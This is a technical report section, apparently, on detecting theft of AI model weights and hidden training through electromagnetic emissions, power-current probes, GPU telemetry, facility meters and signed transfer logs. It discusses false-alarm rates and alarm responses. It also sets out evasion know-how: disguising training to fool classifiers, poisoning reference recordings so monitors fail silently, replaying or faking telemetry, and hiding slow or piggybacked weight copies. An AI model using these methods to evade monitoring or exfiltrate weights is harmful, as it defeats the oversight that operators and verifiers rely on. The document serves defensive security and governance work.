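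Nobody seems to have published such a test on a data-centre accelerator, but a missing heatsink should be easier to notice there. The silicon in a large accelerator weighs perhaps two grams, so 700 watts would at first heat it by about 500 °C per second. The chip would have to shut down almost at once unless the thief replaced the heatsink with cooling that left room for a probe. *Kraken* mentions overheating as a risk to the thief even on the RTX 4090.

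An added resistor may be harder to notice. The one in Karlsruhe was 15 milliohms. At the 700 amperes an accelerator draws, it would cause a drop of 10.5 volts, more than ten times the supply voltage. To keep the drop to 10 millivolts, a thief would need a resistor of about 14 microohms, a thousandth as much, and the chip's sensors might not distinguish so small a drop from ordinary variation.

Thirty seconds is slow for an alarm but fast enough here, because the thief needs hundreds of thousands of measurements or more and can't quickly undo his changes to the board. At 38 passes a second, an hourly test would find a missing heatsink before he had collected half of the 300,000 measurements assumed above. The owner would have to interrupt the service for the test, or use the natural rises and falls in load instead.

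### Why a distant receiver leaves no trace

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) write in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of such attacks, that passive listening is difficult to detect, while attacks that interfere with the machine often leave traces. The Karlsruhe method works because a thief has to interfere with the board before listening closely, but a thief using an antenna in the next room does not alter the machine.

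A probe near the chip causes a disturbance that a coil can sense, but the disturbance fades very quickly as the probe moves away. In the near field, the chip's magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance. The current it induces in the probe produces a second field, which falls with the cube again on the way back, so the effect on the chip falls with the sixth power. At ten times the distance, it is a million times weaker. Farther out the decline is slower, but by then the effect is much too small to separate from those of a moving fan or a person walking past. At that range, an antenna collects energy that has already left the machine, and the chip draws the same current whether or not the antenna is there.

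Some receivers emit a weak signal that could reveal them, but a careful thief can suppress it. Guards may still notice the person or the equipment, and RAND's SL4 rule against devices near the weights would keep a backpack receiver out of the room. Neither measure helps if the thief can listen from a rented office next door.

Distance makes the theft harder, though a thief can partly make up for it by collecting measurements for longer. In open space, the strength of the received signal is inversely proportional to distance, so a receiver at 10 metres needs 100 times as many measurements as one at one metre. The test on the RTX 4090 would need 200 million measurements at 10 metres, which would take about two months on a server making 38 passes a second.

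Shielding is much more effective because the number of measurements the thief needs grows with the square of the reduction in signal strength. A metal enclosure that weakens the signal by a factor of 1,000 increases the number of measurements by a factor of a million. The 2 million measurements at one metre would become 2 trillion, which would take nearly 1,700 years at the same rate. *Kraken* concludes that metal shielding would solve the problem in the far field, but that it is harder to rely on in the near field, where the thief has full access to the machine and could get inside the shield. Shielding therefore works well with sensors, because it forces the thief to come inside, where lid alarms, coils and temperature tests can detect him.

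The SL5 draft's shielded racks would have to cover the gaps for air, power and network cables too.

Jamming is a weaker alternative. When Xiao and colleagues put a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer, their accuracy for layers fell from 97.1 to 88.4 percent. At two metres, the access point had almost no effect. A stronger jammer would disrupt legitimate radio traffic and add a transmitter to a room that is supposed to have none. Xiao and colleagues also suggest running dummy networks alongside the real one to hide its signal, but this uses accelerator time that the owner could sell.

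### Leaks through the defender's own recordings

An owner who installs probes or current sensors to detect theft records the same kind of signals as a listener, from a better position. A thief who copies the recordings can analyse them at leisure without approaching the machine.

How much an owner's recordings reveal depends on how the owner makes them. Maia and colleagues' recordings, at 47,000 readings a second, revealed the structure of a network but nothing about its weights. If a network's structure is already public, its owner loses little if such recordings leak. In *BarraCUDA*, finding any trace of the weights required at least 5 billion readings a second.

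Slower recordings can also reveal information about the weights. The far-field test in *Kraken* took only 4 million readings a second, with the receiver tuned to a narrow band around the chip's clock frequency, where variations in signal strength carried that information. At four bytes per reading, a recording takes up about 1.4 terabytes a day, which is cheap to store. Nobody has established a rate slow enough to be safe for a data-centre accelerator.

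Continuous monitoring also collects measurements faster than most thieves could. At 38 passes a second, a server makes 3.3 million passes a day, more than *Kraken* used for its far-field test. The thief would still need to know the inputs, but many services log their users' requests. An owner who stores those logs with the sensor recordings gives a thief both the inputs and the measurements.

The simplest precaution is to record no faster than the alarm requires, analyse the readings on the spot and delete them. Any that the owner has to keep as reference recordings need the same protection as the weights. Access to sensors inside the chip also matters. Bauer and colleagues note that their sensors can take up to 5.2 million readings a second, and suggest delaying any program that reads them abnormally often.

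A state or company that agrees to let a verifier monitor its hardware may still refuse a fast sensor, arguing that the recordings could expose its models. The experiments on small GPUs support this concern. The verifier could instead offer a slower sensor, or a sealed device that both sides have inspected and reports only its conclusion. The slower sensor is easier to agree on but gives the verifier less evidence of what the accelerator is doing.

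## Reading an accelerator's activity from its power draw

What a verifier could still learn from a slower sensor depends on what shows up in an accelerator's power draw. Several studies from 2026 measured this with sensors that took between one and ten million readings a second. Most tested whether power readings could show if a chip was training a model or only running one, because proposed agreements on AI would restrict training. A 2024 study looked for altered weights. None of these studies involved copying a model, so their success rates don't measure how reliably theft can be detected.

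### From a supply cable to a label

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured a single H200 NVL, a version of the H200 on a plug-in card, using a Rogowski coil clamped around the card's power cable. The coil is a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, so it can be installed without cutting the cable or touching the conductor. Rogowski coils can't measure a steady current, and this one responded only to variations between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz.

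A digitiser took ten million readings of the signal a second for five seconds, or 50 million readings per recording. A program reduced each recording to 30 numbers, called features. Twenty-two of them describe how the variation in the current is spread across frequencies, including the share that falls in each of 14 bands. The other eight describe timing, such as how often a pattern repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. None depends on the overall strength of the current. If half the variation lies in one band, the feature for that band is 0.5 whether the swings are large or small.

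The last step is a classifier, in this case two random forests. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. One forest separated AI work from everything else, and the other separated training from inference (running a finished model).

Training is recognisable because each step has two phases that inference lacks. Both training and inference run a forward pass, in which the chip computes the model's output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update stands out most. The current dips during the update because the chip is moving data to and from memory instead of calculating.

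The researchers made 930 power recordings, ten of each workload. The workloads were inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 other activities such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. The classifier put 97 percent of the recordings in the right class (training, inference or non-AI work) when tested on models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55 percent, because 510 of the 930 were of training.

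A 3 percent error rate is low for a single recording but high for continuous monitoring. An hour contains 720 five-second windows, so the classifier would mislabel about 22 of them on each chip, though not every wrong label would raise an alarm.

The sensor can be much slower than the one the researchers used. When they reduced their recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6 percent. The $3 magnetic sensor in the 2021 experiment was faster than that, and its recordings did not expose any weights. An operator who refuses a ten-megahertz probe might therefore accept one that is 256 times slower, and the verifier would lose little accuracy.

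### Training in disguise

An operator could disguise training by changing the program so that the accelerator's current looks more like it does during inference. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of four such disguises, using the same 17 models. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the models for which they report the slowdown.

They tested the classifier on each disguise, first as it was and then after "hardening" it with examples of the other three. The table gives the share of disguised recordings that each version recognised as training. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals across the models.

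| Disguise | Original classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Updates rearranged | 100% | 100% |
| Training slowed down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA training mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The disguise that was hardest to detect used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Its updates took up only about 1 percent of each five-second recording, too little to shift features calculated over the whole recording.

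The added rule tests for the update itself by scoring the dip in current. It divides the current's lowest average strength over any 20 milliseconds by the typical strength in the recording, then subtracts the result from 1. If the current normally has a strength of 100 and falls to 32 during an update, the dip scores 0.68, which was about the median for this disguise. The hardened classifier changed its label to "training" only if the score was above 0.32. The dip also had to consist mainly of low frequencies, because an idle chip produces dips too.

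The researchers set that threshold just high enough to cause no new false alarms in their 930 ordinary recordings. When they set it using only some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, some false alarms appeared. They also designed the rule after seeing the disguise it was meant to catch. The figure of 98 percent therefore applies to a disguise the verifier already knows about, and 48 to 88 percent is a better guide for a new one that an operator invents.

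### Learning only the permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the operator declares what a chip will do, and the verifier makes a reference recording of that work. Any later activity that does not resemble the recording raises an alarm, so the verifier does not need to anticipate disguises.

Kimpson also clamped a Rogowski coil to the supply of one H200 NVL but took about 200,000 readings a second. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip handled a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The chip also did training, both undisguised and under five kinds of disguise, and work unrelated to AI.

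An isolation forest learns the permitted work from five-second windows of the recordings, with a new window starting every second. It repeatedly splits the set of windows at random feature values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each window from the rest. An unusual window is separated after a few splits and gets a high score. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of permitted windows exceeded in separate recordings made on another day. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

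This program was built without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, whichever disguise was used. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which 188 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, were hidden among permitted inference. It detected all 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

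The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the 28.5 minutes the chip spent generating answers, but that test was so short that the true rate while generating could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The day's recordings included no permitted prompt reading.

The margin was also thin. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this monitor, and it would need recordings of far more kinds of permitted work for a commercial service than for one small model.

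An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did ordinary calculations unrelated to AI. It also flagged every window of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded each update. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. Copying weights would also be undeclared work, but he did not test whether it changes the current enough for the monitor to detect.

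Kimpson also took classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tested them on his own recordings. The hardened version labelled every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The original version did so for only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one run in which training shared the chip with inference. These classifiers were not exact copies of the published ones, since Kimpson's version reached 91 percent accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings instead of 97. Even so, a classifier's accuracy on one set of recordings is a poor guide to how it will label unfamiliar workloads.

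### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method depends entirely on the reference recording, which is divided into a learning set and a threshold set. The program learns what permitted work looks like from the first, and the threshold comes from the second. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some permitted work out of the recording or adding training to it.

If a permitted activity is missing from both sets, the verifier can see that something is wrong. With only answer generation in the reference, the monitor was useless because it was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle.

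A "silent" failure is more dangerous because the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work. This happened when the threshold set included idle time but the learning set did not. The program gave idle windows high scores because it had not been trained on any, and those scores raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

| Learning set | Threshold set | Hidden episodes missed | Alarms on permitted work |
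|---|---|---|---|
| All permitted work | Answers, idle | 0 of 188 | One |
| Answers only | Answers only | Few could be tested, as an alarm was already on for 164 | Almost constant while idle |
| Answers only | Answers, idle | 188 of 188 | None |

A dishonest operator could make the monitor fail silently by training a model during the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to a threshold set of 340, the monitor missed every window of the hidden training run that most resembled permitted work. When training made up 7 percent of the learning set, the monitor no longer flagged an ordinary training run of the same kind.

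The main remedy is for the verifier to witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. When an owner is guarding its own weights, the monitor may learn to treat copying as normal if a thief's software is already copying data during the recording. Radio and impedance sensors have the same problem.

The recording should also cover several days. In a rough test, Kimpson made references from about four minutes of answer generation on one day. These references flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the original run.

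A verifier can test whether a monitor has failed silently by openly running training on the chip and checking that an alarm goes off. The monitor with idle time only in its threshold set flagged 0.17 percent of such training, so one test would have revealed the fault. But the monitor with 18 windows of training in its threshold set still flagged more than 99.6 percent of open training, so it would have passed the test. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work might. The verifier should also run permitted work that was not used to build the monitor, to check whether the reference is complete.

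### Who controls the readings

Accelerators already report their own power draw, so a verifier might not need a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips provide through standard software: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Collecting them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip.

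The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it worked nearly as well on a GPU model it had not been trained on. But it mistook other work for training in 3.06 percent of cases, which at one decision every 30 seconds would be nearly four false alarms an hour on each chip.

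They also tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. On average, it recognised 95 percent of the disguises it had not been trained on, excluding those designed with knowledge of its inner workings. It recognised 43 to 87 percent of the excluded disguises. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to recognise, with a rate of at least 99.6 percent, because the GPUs have to exchange data in a distinctive way.

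Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the defender an advantage, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. An operator can spread out that energy use or do less training, but can't eliminate the difference.

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. They reach the verifier through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent them or replay readings from an earlier, permitted job. A better classifier would not help, because the false readings would look genuine. A thief who has taken control of the server could deceive its owner in the same way.

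Rahman and Tajdari list what trustworthy telemetry would need. The chip must have a protected way to read its own sensors. It must sign each reading with a key stored in hardware, and include a fresh value from the verifier so that old readings can't be reused. Trustworthy telemetry also needs proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Meeting these requirements is a hardware security problem much like protecting the attestation keys that researchers stole in 2025.

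A verifier's own probe avoids these problems because it measures the current directly. To change its readings without tampering with it, the operator has to change how much current the chip draws, which usually means changing the work and accepting the drawbacks. But the probe provides only one signal, while telemetry provides nine. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that a regulator would need tamper-resistant probes and probably a continuous presence on site. The probe's position matters too. Kimpson notes that his probe missed the current that the card drew through its slot in the server.

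GPU telemetry and external power measurements can be used to check each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's telemetry with readings from a smart plug that measured the power of the whole computer. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. For several methods of disguising AI training, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise put a heavy load on the main processor, which the GPU's telemetry did not cover.

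### One meter for a whole facility

Putting a probe on every accelerator would mean installing and protecting a lot of equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter on a facility's supply could detect a large training run. They had no access to such a facility, so they used simulated power readings.

When thousands of chips train one model together, they all calculate and then all wait while they exchange results, so the facility's power rises and falls about once a second. The timing drifts because each step lasts as long as the slowest chip takes. A test for a fixed frequency therefore soon loses the signal. In simulations, such a test detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 59 percent of those with slight drift.

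The researchers adapted a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame, compared with the typical strength in that frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score, where

score = average contrast along the path − average penalty for changing frequency

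The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a frequency's strength and the typical strength, so a frequency ten times stronger than the typical one adds 2.3 to the path's score. Each move of 0.0625 hertz between frames subtracts 1. A training cycle keeps a high score as its frequency drifts because the path can follow it. The random ups and downs in power draw during inference do not form such a path.

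The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, which would mean about one false alarm every eight hours. The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over one second would completely hide a one-second cycle, because every reading would cover one full rise and fall in power.

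Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step often defeated the method. The strongest form hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. But a training run lasts for days or months, and the verifier can combine the evidence from many windows. In simulations of this disguise, the combined test caught 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day-long run. In training experiments with a small model, an operator using the disguise needed roughly two to almost four times as much computing to get the same result.

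The method detects a regular cycle in power draw, but training isn't the only thing that can produce one. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, the researchers measured a cycle caused by the card's own power control. Large batches of inference may also produce a regular cycle. Batteries or capacitors between the chips and the meter could smooth the cycle away, and a facility might install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. The simulations did not include enough energy storage to smooth out the cycle. The researchers suggest measuring on the chips' side of the storage, where the cycle would still be visible.

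### How much hidden computation a meter can rule out

Some proposed agreements would limit the amount of computation instead of the type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power meter alone puts only a weak limit on how much work a chip could have done, even though every operation uses energy.

The total energy is the sum of three parts:

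energy = *a* × declared operations + *c* × hidden operations + overhead

Here *a* and *c* are the energy per operation, and overhead includes such things as leakage and cooling. The verifier measures only the total. It doesn't know *a* exactly, because the energy of a multiplication depends partly on the numbers being multiplied. It has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, so an operator whose declared work is cheap can spend the difference on hidden work. The most that can be hidden is

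hidden operations = [(*a*max − *a*min) × declared operations + range of overhead] / *c*min

On an A100, the researchers measured *a*, the energy per operation, at between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 16-bit arithmetic. Hidden eight-bit operations used as little as 0.51 picojoules each, and the overhead varied by 41.2 watts. The chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so if it spends 42 percent of one second on declared work, it does 131 trillion operations. Their energy use is uncertain by 143 joules, and the overhead adds another 41 joules of uncertainty. Those 184 joules could power about 361 trillion hidden operations, which would just fit into the remaining 58 percent of the second because the chip does eight-bit operations twice as fast.

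The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do in a full second of 16-bit operations. This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once. In a test, the researchers hid 41 percent without using more energy than an honest run. The true limit for this chip lies between these two figures.

More information narrows the gap. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

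| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the two examples of model layers tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

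The result in the second row is already hard to achieve, because outsiders currently have no way to verify the chip's clock speed. Without that check, repeating the declared work leaves the limit at around 100 percent. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what an operator would want to hide. The researchers read the energy from the A100's own counter and assumed a perfect meter, so an external meter would leave more room for hidden work.

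For theft, even a tight limit of this kind would help little, since copying weights takes hardly any arithmetic.

### Detecting altered weights

*Resilience Analysis of Electromagnetic Side-channels against Weight Perturbations* (Yilmaz and Keromytis, 2024) used a chip's electromagnetic emissions to detect when someone had changed a model's weights. An attacker might change them to plant a hidden function that responds only to certain inputs. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether a picture showed a military aircraft, and ran it on two small NVIDIA graphics cards. They placed a probe close to the back of each card, where there is no heatsink.

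The researchers first recorded the unaltered network's signals as a reference, or "golden sample". They then set some of the weights in a layer to zero or added random noise to them, and compared the new signals with the reference.

Setting 20 percent of a layer's nodes to zero lowered the network's accuracy from 86.5 percent by at most about two percentage points, so a check of its answers could easily miss the change. The card's emissions changed only while it was processing the altered layer. Adding noise changed the emissions from that layer onwards. The method worked poorly when only a small share of a convolutional layer's weights had been set to zero (such layers reuse a few weights across the whole image). It worked better on layers with more weights.

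Of these experiments, only this one concerns the weights themselves, but it detects tampering rather than copying. Copying a model leaves its weights unchanged, so the signal from running it would still match the golden sample.

An owner could use the same principle to confirm that a machine is running the intended model. In the doctoral thesis *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) identified neural networks on FPGAs by their power fingerprints. Meyers also used on-chip voltage sensors to detect hardware faults and inputs unlike those the network was built for. Because these sensors are part of the chip, a verifier would have to trust the path that carries their readings off it, as with any other telemetry.

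## From recognising a workload to detecting a copy

Copying a model doesn't change how it runs, so a sensor meant to detect theft would have to detect the copying itself. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this on an accelerator. Any account of what a sensor would measure during a copy is therefore an inference from hardware speeds and from measurements made for other purposes.

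The recordings closest to a theft come from the two studies of current in an H200. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a chip copying data within its own memory and receiving data over PCIe, ten times each, as examples of work unrelated to AI. They did not record data leaving the chip. Kimpson lists a "copying control" among his training runs but reports no separate result for it. His monitor flagged every window of non-AI work, including programs that, like a copy, read a lot of memory and calculate little. But those programs ran alone on the chip, whereas a thief would probably copy the weights while the chip was serving users as usual.

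### One extra reading of the weights

To copy a model, an accelerator reads each weight from HBM once and sends it out over a link, without multiplying anything. The expected signature is sustained memory reads and a busy outgoing link, with little arithmetic. This combination should stand out on an otherwise idle chip.

A copy is harder to detect on a busy chip because generating answers, like copying, involves heavy memory reading and relatively little arithmetic. Kimpson notes that memory speed limits answer generation, while computing speed limits the reading of prompts. The copy also adds little to the memory traffic. At 64 gigabytes a second, the slower estimate for PCIe, sending out a chip's 125 gigabytes of weights takes about two seconds. In that time the chip could read all its weights about 76 times for its normal work, and the copy adds one more reading, or 1.3 percent.

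The copy would also use little extra power, about 5 watts on a chip that draws 700, assuming that reading and sending take 10 picojoules per bit. The current probes in both studies can't register a steady increase. They might register an indirect effect, such as a slightly slower rhythm of passes through the model, but ordinary changes in customer demand also affect that rhythm.

The PCIe link is a more promising place to detect a copy. When one server runs the whole model, its accelerators exchange results over NVLink, and PCIe mostly carries prompts and answers, which are small. A copy over PCIe would raise that traffic from very little to the link's maximum. The telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari collected once a second includes PCIe traffic, so a full-speed copy would span about two readings. However, a thief who controls the server could falsify those readings.

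An external sensor on the network connection would be harder to deceive. In *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a magnetic probe near a network adapter, the device that connects a computer to its network. Their classifier labelled each one-second stretch of the signal as ordinary use of a website or one of seven kinds of attack, such as flooding the site with requests, and was right 80.5 percent of the time.

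None of the seven attacks was data theft, and the examples of ordinary use included file downloads, so the classifier may have learned to treat a large outgoing transfer as normal. It also mislabelled about 7.5 percent of the recordings of ordinary use as attacks, or about 270 false alarms an hour if it classified one recording every second. The USB adapter ran at one gigabit per second, while AI servers have adapters hundreds of times faster.

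### Two seconds against three

The median delay before Kimpson's monitor detected hidden training was 3.0 seconds. A two-second copy would be over by then.

The monitor needs three unusual five-second windows, starting a second apart, to raise an alarm. A two-second copy fills at most 40 percent of any window. The first window to contain the whole copy closes up to a second after the copy ends, and the third closes two seconds after that. The alarm could come sooner only if windows containing part of the copy also looked unusual. The shortest training episode in the test lasted 5.1 seconds, so the test did not measure how well the monitor detects two-second events.

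Authorised transfers already run at this speed. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent a model with one trillion parameters from 256 training accelerators to 128 others in about 1.2 seconds. Their system writes directly into the receiving machine's memory without involving its processor, so software on that machine may have no record of when the data arrived unless the sender attaches a notice.

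A sensor that made ten decisions a second could respond faster, but it would make 36,000 decisions an hour. Even an error rate of one in a million would then cause a false alarm on each chip about every 28 hours.

An alarm that comes after the copy can still be useful, because the weights may have only reached the server's host memory or another machine in the building. The thief would then still have to send them outside, which takes much longer if the owner caps outgoing bandwidth. Closing the building's outgoing connection might keep the copy inside, whereas erasing the original after three seconds would not recover it.

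### Why a sensor can't recognise permission

Even a perfect sensor for copying would react to many transfers that the owner wants. Loading a model moves all its weights, but towards the accelerator, so a sensor that can tell the direction of traffic could rule it out. Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training so that developers can resume after a failure) travel outwards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes saving a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 training steps and, in a later stage, 14.5 terabytes every two steps. Each save begins by copying data from the accelerators into host memory, as a thief might.

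Reinforcement learning produces still more transfers. One group of accelerators generates answers, while another uses scored answers to adjust the weights and then sends the new weights to the first group. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that large systems transfer weights this way every few minutes to tens of minutes, sending terabytes to thousands of chips, some of them in a different data centre.

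A system that made one authorised transfer every ten minutes would make about 52,600 a year. If a thief made one more that year and an alarm went off for every transfer, only about one alarm in 52,600 would be for a theft.

Legitimate transfers can also happen while the chips are doing a lot of arithmetic. *Checkmate* (2025) describes checkpoint systems that copy the model's state while the chips continue to calculate. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends weights directly from one accelerator to another while training continues. A thief's copy could involve the same chip, link and data as an authorised one. The two would differ in who requested the copy and where it was going, which a probe on the chip can't measure.

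An owner could make theft easier to recognise by banning weight transfers out of servers that only answer requests. But this would rule out some useful designs. In the system Ye and colleagues built, accelerators that are generating answers also supply weights to other machines, including those restarting after a failure.

These servers would still send some traffic even under such a rule. Licker and colleagues describe services in which one group of accelerators processes the prompt and sends its intermediate results to another group, which generates the answer. The data leaves in bursts, layer by layer, while the chips are still calculating. A sensor would have to distinguish those bursts from pieces of the weights.

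### Matching transfers against signed logs

A monitor needs a separate record to tell which transfers are authorised. Before each authorised transfer, the software that schedules it could log the source, destination, size and start time, and sign the entry with a protected key. The monitor would compare the sensor's readings with these entries and raise an alarm for any transfer that did not match one. If the log listed a transfer of 40 gigabytes but the link carried 64 gigabytes a second for two seconds, 88 of the 128 gigabytes would be unexplained.

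Parts of such a log already exist. The central server in the system by Ye and colleagues tracks which machines hold each version of the weights, and directs a machine that needs a version to one that has it. The weights never pass through this server. A thief who read them directly from another machine's memory would bypass the server, leaving a transfer on the link with no matching log entry.

The monitor also has to match the timing of its readings to the log. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) did something similar to check whether attackers had interfered with programs on a GPU. They added a small burst of recognisable activity before and after each program, so that a verifier could line up readings from the chip's own performance counters with a reference. Without this alignment, scheduling delays cause false alarms. In controlled tests of four kinds of attack,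 none of which was theft, the method detected up to 100 percent of interference, with false alarms as low as zero.

A transfer's duration is a poor measure of its size. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), sending 260 gigabytes of weights to six groups of accelerators took 15 to 18 seconds, although the network could carry the data to each receiving machine in about 0.7 seconds. Most of the time went into gathering, converting and loading the weights. The sensor would therefore have to measure the traffic itself. If its measurements were accurate only to within 5 percent, a thief could hide 6.25 gigabytes in each authorised 125-gigabyte transfer. At one transfer every ten minutes, the thief could take a chip's entire share in 20 transfers, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

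A slow copy is harder still to detect. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a chip's share would take about three and a half hours but use less than 1/6,000 of the PCIe link's capacity. Adding up traffic over a longer period would help only if the measurements were very accurate. A link averaging one gigabyte a second moves about 86 terabytes a day, so a 1 percent error is about 860 gigabytes, nearly seven times the share.

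Signed logs are also only as trustworthy as the machine that signs them, because a thief who controls the scheduling software can have it sign an entry for his own transfer. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. Two people could approve an occasional export, but they could hardly approve an update every ten minutes.

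The draft also warns that a thief may combine operations that are each authorised, and says current accelerators have no defence against this. For example, a routine checkpoint followed by a routine backup could put the weights somewhere the thief can reach, and both transfers would match the log. Thiergart and colleagues point to research on accelerators that check the order of their tasks as well as each task. They also suggest running only programs that the owner has shown cannot leak data, alone or in combination.

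### False alarms on 10,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, the owner would need about 190 people investigating at all times.

The real number could be very different because the estimate extrapolates from one chip that was mostly idle. At the upper limit for a chip generating answers, 6.3 an hour, the fleet's total would be 63,000 an hour. A monitor designed to detect copying might also do better or worse.

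The estimate also treats alarms on different chips as independent. A software update or a voltage dip could set off thousands at once. For a given rate per chip, the average number of alarms would stay the same, but the worst hour would have many more.

Erasing the weights automatically would require a far lower false-alarm rate. In a year, 10,000 chips run for about 88 million chip-hours, so an owner who accepts one false erasure a year needs a monitor with one false alarm per 88 million chip-hours, about ten million times lower than the measured rate. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor runs for *T* chip-hours without a false alarm, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below 3/*T*. Proving the required rate would therefore mean running all 10,000 chips for three years without a false alarm.

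Combining sensors would reduce false alarms. Suppose a second sensor has the same false-alarm rate and the owner acts only when both go off within ten seconds of each other. If their errors are independent, the fleet would average about 17 false alarms a day instead of 27,000. However, two sensors on the same server share its power supply, temperature and workload, so their errors may well coincide.

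### Choosing a response

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the alarm does. The table assumes a fleet of 10,000 chips and an owner who sets the limits in the fourth column.

| Response | Effect on a theft | Cost of a false alarm | Limit for the fleet | Chip-hours per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | None until someone acts | Ten minutes of work | 10 an hour | 1,000 |
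| Pause outgoing transfers for five seconds | Delays the copy while the monitor checks the log | A short delay | 1,100 an hour | About 9 |
| Withdraw keys | Blocks access to encrypted copies and links, but not to plaintext already taken | Minutes of lost service | One a day | 240,000 |
| Erase the weights | Removes one server's copy | Reloading, and perhaps lost training | One a year | 88 million |

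A short pause is the only one of these responses that would be practical at the measured rate of false alarms. If each false alarm stopped an eight-chip server for five seconds, 1,100 false alarms an hour would reduce the fleet's capacity by about 0.13 percent. Pauses would disrupt training more, because thousands of chips may have to wait for the slowest. If all 10,000 chips were training one model, at least one would be paused about 79 percent of the time, so the training would almost stop.

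The pause gives the monitor time to check the log before anyone else has to act. If it finds no matching entry, it can keep the block in place and alert staff, who can withdraw the keys if they can't explain the transfer. Withdrawing keys is easier to reverse than erasure, but it has to happen before the thief has the weights in plaintext.

Erasure is better suited to an alarm that shows someone has entered the machine, because it stops a thief from probing whatever is still in memory. It does little against copying by malicious software, which may have finished before the alarm. Even if an owner accepted one false erasure a day rather than one a year, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 27,000 times lower than the measured one.

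### Alarms that someone triggers on purpose

An automatic response also gives an attacker a way to cause an outage. Any undeclared work can set off an alarm like Kimpson's. If that alarm erased the weights, anyone able to run a small program on the server could shut down the service. In the method by Almusaddar and colleagues, a program that fails the check can't continue, so someone who could disturb the readings might be able to stop another user's work.

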